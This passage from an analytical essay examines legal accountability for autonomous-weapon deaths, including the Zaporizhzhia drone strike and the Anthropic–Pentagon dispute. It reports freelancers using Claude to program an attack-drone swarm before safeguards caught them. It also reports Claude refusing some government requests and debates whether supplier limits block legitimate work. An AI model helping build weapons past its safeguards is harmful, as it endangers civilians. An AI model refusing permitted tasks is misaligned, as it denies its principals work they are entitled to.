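The wrecked tractor would look the same in all four versions, so only records could tell an investigator which one had happened. Four kinds would do most of the work:

- **The settings at launch.** These are the threshold, search zone, time limit and software version, with the name of whoever last changed each one.
- **What the weapon detected.** It would have to transmit its images and scores before impact, since it destroys itself in the strike. When jamming prevents this, the launch unit should at least keep a copy of the software and settings.
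- **The advice.** Staff would record the error rate they gave the commander, where it came from, and any objection.
- **Earlier mistakes.** A shared list of false alarms would show when a commander should have stopped trusting a test report.

An investigator from outside the chain of command should be able to obtain all of these records. A unit that holds the only copy can lose it, and its senior officers have an interest in blaming a junior operator's error.

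The most useful legal change would be to make it an offence to recklessly launch an autonomous weapon, or recklessly change its limits, when this kills civilians. States could put this into national law without waiting for the ICC's members to amend the Rome Statute. The offence would cover the case of the ignored warning, where the commander's fault is greatest. Drake argues that lowering the mental standard would not solve the problem, and she is right about the false error rate and the launch that broke no rule, because nobody in the brigade was reckless in either case. The offence need not deter commanders from taking justified risks, since taking a justified risk is not reckless.

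States could also change the law of command responsibility so that prosecutors need not prove a subordinate's guilt. A commander who knows, or should know, that a weapon keeps hitting civilian objects would have to suspend its use and report the errors. Failing to do so would be an offence.

In its two further years, the expert group could restore the duty to investigate, using the wording in the December 2025 draft, and define traceability as Britain did. The new text would have to create the duty expressly, because Turkey has stated in a reservation in the United Nations record that it does not read any "must" as creating a new duty, and the United States does not think current law requires such mechanisms.

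## What should developers and states answer for?

If the commander in the tractor case relied on a false error rate, the person most at fault may have worked for the manufacturer. Developers decide much of what an autonomous weapon can do to civilians before any commander receives it. A state then decides whether to accept the weapon, and must answer to other states for how its forces use it.

### What developers decide

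| Decision | What it can mean for civilians |
|---|---|
| Training data | Software that has learned from few pictures of farm vehicles may take a tractor for a gun |
| Target classes | The weapon cannot spare a kind of object that it has no way of telling apart |
| Default thresholds | A unit that keeps the default also accepts the weight it gives to civilian deaths |
| Adjustable settings | A commander can lower a threshold in seconds if the menu offers it |
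| Operator's display | A score without the picture behind it gives the operator little chance of noticing a mistake |
| Logging | Investigators cannot establish why the weapon fired if it kept no record |

These choices matter more in an autonomous weapon than in a rifle, because people can make parts of the decision to use force further in advance, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023). States seem to agree that users must know something about how the weapon works and how it will behave in a particular place. Users have to get most of that knowledge from the developer.

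Without a log, it can be impossible to tell even whether AI was used in a strike. According to Hehir, when the United States came under pressure over civilian deaths in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played any part. Software could have recorded any use of AI automatically.

The choice of target classes can limit what a commander can later do to protect civilians. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, describes a Russian project in which freelancers used the company's programming tool to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", and listed Russian equipment to be spared. The software could pick targets, including people, and order a detonation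 without human approval. Anthropic mentions no class for civilians. If there was none, a commander could not protect a farmer by raising the score required for an attack, because a higher score would mean only that the software was more certain the farmer was an enemy.

### Prosecuting or suing the developer

In *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?*, Marta Bo argues that programmers keep real control over an autonomous weapon through design and testing. On that view, a court could attribute a death to the programmers if it resulted from a risk they had built in, even though the weapon determined when to strike.

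The mental element is again the main obstacle to prosecuting developers. An engineer who skimps on testing does not intend to attack civilians. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have written the code in peacetime for a buyer who was not at war. Large teams make prosecution harder still, since the people who gathered the pictures, labelled them and chose the threshold may never have met.

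Prosecutors have a stronger case against programmers who help with a particular plan. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. It might well cover an engineer who knows that a unit will attack petrol stations and trains software to find civilian fuel tanks for it. The ICC could not try the company that employs him, because it tries only individual people.

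A civil claim for a defective product does not require intent. A company also cannot escape liability simply because nobody predicted the exact mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons, points out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and takes account of its ability to keep learning after sale.

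It is hard to say what makes a weapon defective. If the maker promised a false-alarm rate of 5% at some setting and the army accepted it, a weapon that raises false alarms at that rate is working as described. A judge who called it defective would be deciding how an army should weigh civilian lives against destroying enemy guns, which courts avoid. A defect is easier to establish when a test report was false, because the weapon does not perform as described.

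In the United States, two defences stop many such claims before a court reaches that question. One comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out through the escape hatch. Under *Boyle*, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

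Suppose the Pentagon approves a munition with a default threshold of 0.90 and the maker delivers exactly that. If the threshold proved too low, the maker would probably keep the defence. It would probably lose it if it had known that false alarms multiplied in snow and had not told the Pentagon, which gives companies a good reason to be honest. With machine learning, however, officials may have approved a performance figure without knowing which features the software had learned to rely on. A claimant could then argue that nobody in government approved the fault that caused the deaths.

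The other defence is based on the government's immunity from claims arising from wartime combat. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire at, including those they mistake for an enemy, and that suits against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly. On that reasoning, the family on the tractor could not sue an American manufacturer even if its design was careless. Contractors have a weaker defence if they departed from the military's instructions, which was the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a Supreme Court case about a suicide bombing at Bagram air base.

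### What a state owes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main legal check on developers' choices before anyone is killed. It requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could ask what the training images contained, reject a weapon whose software has no category for civilians, or approve a weapon only for use in clear weather.

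But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a regular review procedure. Reviewers consider the expected use, so a weapon approved for use over open desert may later be used over a village. The treaty does not specify how large a software update must be for the weapon to count as new.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a "specific military objective", because a weapon is unlawful everywhere if a force cannot direct it at one. Bruun and colleagues found that experts disagree. Some accept a whole class of targets as specific enough, while others insist on one particular target. Under the stricter reading, a munition that searches for any self-propelled gun would fail its review, however accurate it was. Bruun and colleagues advise states to work through concrete scenarios together, which would at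 least show where governments would approve different weapons.

After a wrongful strike, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for any act of its armed forces that breaches its obligations, even if the soldiers exceeded their orders. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone meant harm, unless the rule that was broken requires intent. They also don't have to identify the person who made the error, such as an engineer who mislabelled a picture. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to pay compensation if the case demands it.

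This still leaves the family on the tractor with nothing if everyone followed the rules, because there was no breach. Even after a breach, victims rarely have a court to go to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally refuse claims over what a foreign army did in war.

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof first proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons in 2016. In *War Torts* (2022), she argues that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Domestic law already applies this principle to some dangerous work, such as blasting, where a builder must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if he was careful.

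The payments have a rough precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655. Each wage-earner's family received $300,000 and each other victim's family $150,000. At $300,000 per death, a launch with a 2% chance of killing five people has an expected cost of $30,000. The commander who lowered the threshold to 0.80 against advice, with about 3.2 expected deaths, would have incurred an expected cost of about $960,000. Having a drone crew check the target first would cost a ministry less than payments of that size.

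A rich state might pay and carry on, so the scheme would have to supplement criminal law, not replace it. Investigators would also have to establish whose weapon killed whom when both sides were firing. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for AI agents would discourage their use if owners could not manage or insure the risk. That is a drawback for businesses, but discouraging use may be the aim with autonomous weapons. The larger obstacle is political, because delegates who in September would not accept a duty to investigate are unlikely to accept a duty to pay. A government could still promise on its own to pay for harm its weapons cause.

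### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six Molniyas, cheap Russian fixed-wing drones that look like large model aeroplanes, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

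Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot had guided the drone, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drones had no antennas, and each carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was trained to attack. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and the software was to choose the exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

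Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone's autonomy is therefore well supported but not independently established.

**The launching unit** had the best chance of preventing the deaths. Its members chose the petrol station, and a street map would have shown them the apartment building beside it. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to the fighting, and nothing published indicates that this one did. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia's trials had been targeting pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

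Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. A prosecutor may not have to answer that, because intentionally attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, and people deliberately sent the drone to this station. The ICC has jurisdiction over crimes in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants, partly on that charge, for four senior Russian officers and officials over strikes on the electricity supply. Identifying the unit and proving what its members knew about the station would be much harder.

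The software's developers are unknown. They must have known what the drone would look for, because they trained it. They could have excluded propane tanks as targets, or made the drone turn back when it could not clear a building. The fatal error was in the flight, so a review that tested only target recognition would have missed it. Because the developers chose propane tanks as a target, residents now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse the software. The city also has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

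**The makers of AI models** are less connected to this strike than some coverage suggests. Anthropic does not link the freelancers' swarm to Zaporizhzhia. The freelancers' project involved a different type of drone and began in mid-May, the same month that Ukraine says Russia started its tests over the city. The freelancers said they had money from Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify that claim and judged that they were not a state body.

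The project is still relevant to what a model maker can prevent. The freelancers hid their location with commercial VPNs, and eight of their nine accounts did only ordinary work. Anthropic banned them all, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* points out that its safeguards had not stopped the work immediately and that Claude had clearly moved it forward. Anthropic can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable, because its own tests, reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), showed models doing some military tasks that only scarce experts could do before. It has since added software to detect weapons work. A blocked team can also switch to another model. A Chinese weapons researcher in the same threat report was already running one on an internal network.

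Nvidia had notice of the general problem, because Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in another Russian attack drone, the V2U, in June 2025. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that they are consumer products available second-hand, and that it cannot track them after sale. Variants start at $249, and US controls on data-centre AI chips do not cover them. The company could press distributors harder, but it could not have known about this drone. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and a distributor in Texas over chips in other Russian weapons, so an American court may decide how much care a chip maker owes to people harmed by weapons that contain its resold chips.

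**Russia** chose to test an experimental weapon over an inhabited city. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it should have reviewed the weapon first, and it is responsible for what the unit did. The families may be able to claim compensation. A Register of Damage in The Hague has recorded claims against Russia since 2024, and in December 2025 European and other states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide them. Nobody has yet secured the money to pay compensation. Because the invasion was unlawful, Russia's duty to repair the harm does not depend on which target the software selected. Ukraine, which according to Meduza has tested drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, would owe the same duties if one of them went wrong.

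### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The makers of general-purpose AI can also try to limit what an army does with it. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In February 2026, after the company refused, he and President Trump accused it of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

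Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. Pentagon officials had a different concern about reliability, saying commanders could not be certain that Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic built a version for national security work but kept its two restrictions, and a later disagreement over an overseas operation deepened the Pentagon's doubts.

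Rival companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI did too, but published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them out of weapons that have no network connection. The clause is weaker than Anthropic's ban because US policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement, and the Pentagon could weaken OpenAI's limit by loosening that policy.

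The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found Anthropic's designation under one of them unlawful. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. PJ Media explains that this law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the company lost its place because it refused contract terms.

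Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law treats "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in department work. Other parts of the government could still buy it, and Judge Lin's decision remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

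### Should a supplier's limit bind a commander?

The best argument for letting a supplier set a limit is that the supplier knows the product. If its tests show that a model cannot tell a tractor from a gun, the supplier should be able to refuse to sell the model for work that depends on telling them apart, just as a crane maker can refuse to certify a crane for a load heavier than it can safely lift. The army loses nothing it was entitled to and can buy from someone else.

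But a supplier is not accountable to voters and has no soldiers under fire. Its limits may also block work that protects civilians. A model that refuses to read intercepted messages that describe violence could miss a warning of an attack on a village. Because the limits are voluntary, the supplier could drop them to win a large contract.

When a limit is written into the contract, the buyer knows beforehand what the product will not do, and commanders can plan around it. If the supplier changes the product after forces have come to depend on it, they can be left without it in the middle of a battle. Katsas's majority feared that kind of change, while Henderson saw only openly stated restrictions. She has the stronger argument about such restrictions, at least as a matter of policy. A supplier should be able to refuse a use and to keep a safeguard that the buyer tested and accepted. It should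 not be able to alter a fielded system without the buyer's agreement, whether to tighten its limits or to loosen them.

Suppliers' limits are a poor substitute for public rules. When one supplier refused, the Pentagon replaced it with others that agreed. Anthropic's ban also does not cover decision-support systems. Money.bg reported that the company's AI had helped direct strikes on more than 6,000 targets in Iran, but people approved the strikes, so the ban did not apply.

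### Rules that do not depend on intent

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that bases responsibility on more than what individuals intended. It would place enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. He argues that the law treats each attack as one deliberate decision, whereas a swarm spreads the decision over many machines. Once jamming cuts the link to the swarm, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch. He also points out that the UN experts' report assigns no responsibility to the companies.

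A state can already be held responsible without proof of intent. Russia is responsible for Tetiana Bubynets's death in Zaporizhzhia whether or not anyone meant to kill her. A new treaty that merely repeated this rule would add little. Existing law falls short when a death involves no breach, when no tribunal can hear the claim, or when contractor defences protect the company at fault.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that once a drone has flown without a link, nobody can verify what it targeted. The Zaporizhzhia case is a partial exception, but only because the designers had left the computer unencrypted. Most armies will encrypt theirs, so a treaty would have to require records of what was targeted. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* also calls for forensic investigators who can determine whether a force used a weapon negligently.

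Companies' liability should be narrower than he suggests. Holding Nvidia responsible for every second-hand computer would punish a firm that could have done little to prevent the harm. But a developer that hid a known danger or falsified a test result should be liable, and no contractor defence should protect it. In all other cases, the state could pay the bereaved family first, without making them prove who was at fault. The ministry holds the contract, the test reports and the logs, so it is far better placed than the family to recover the money from a company that misled it.
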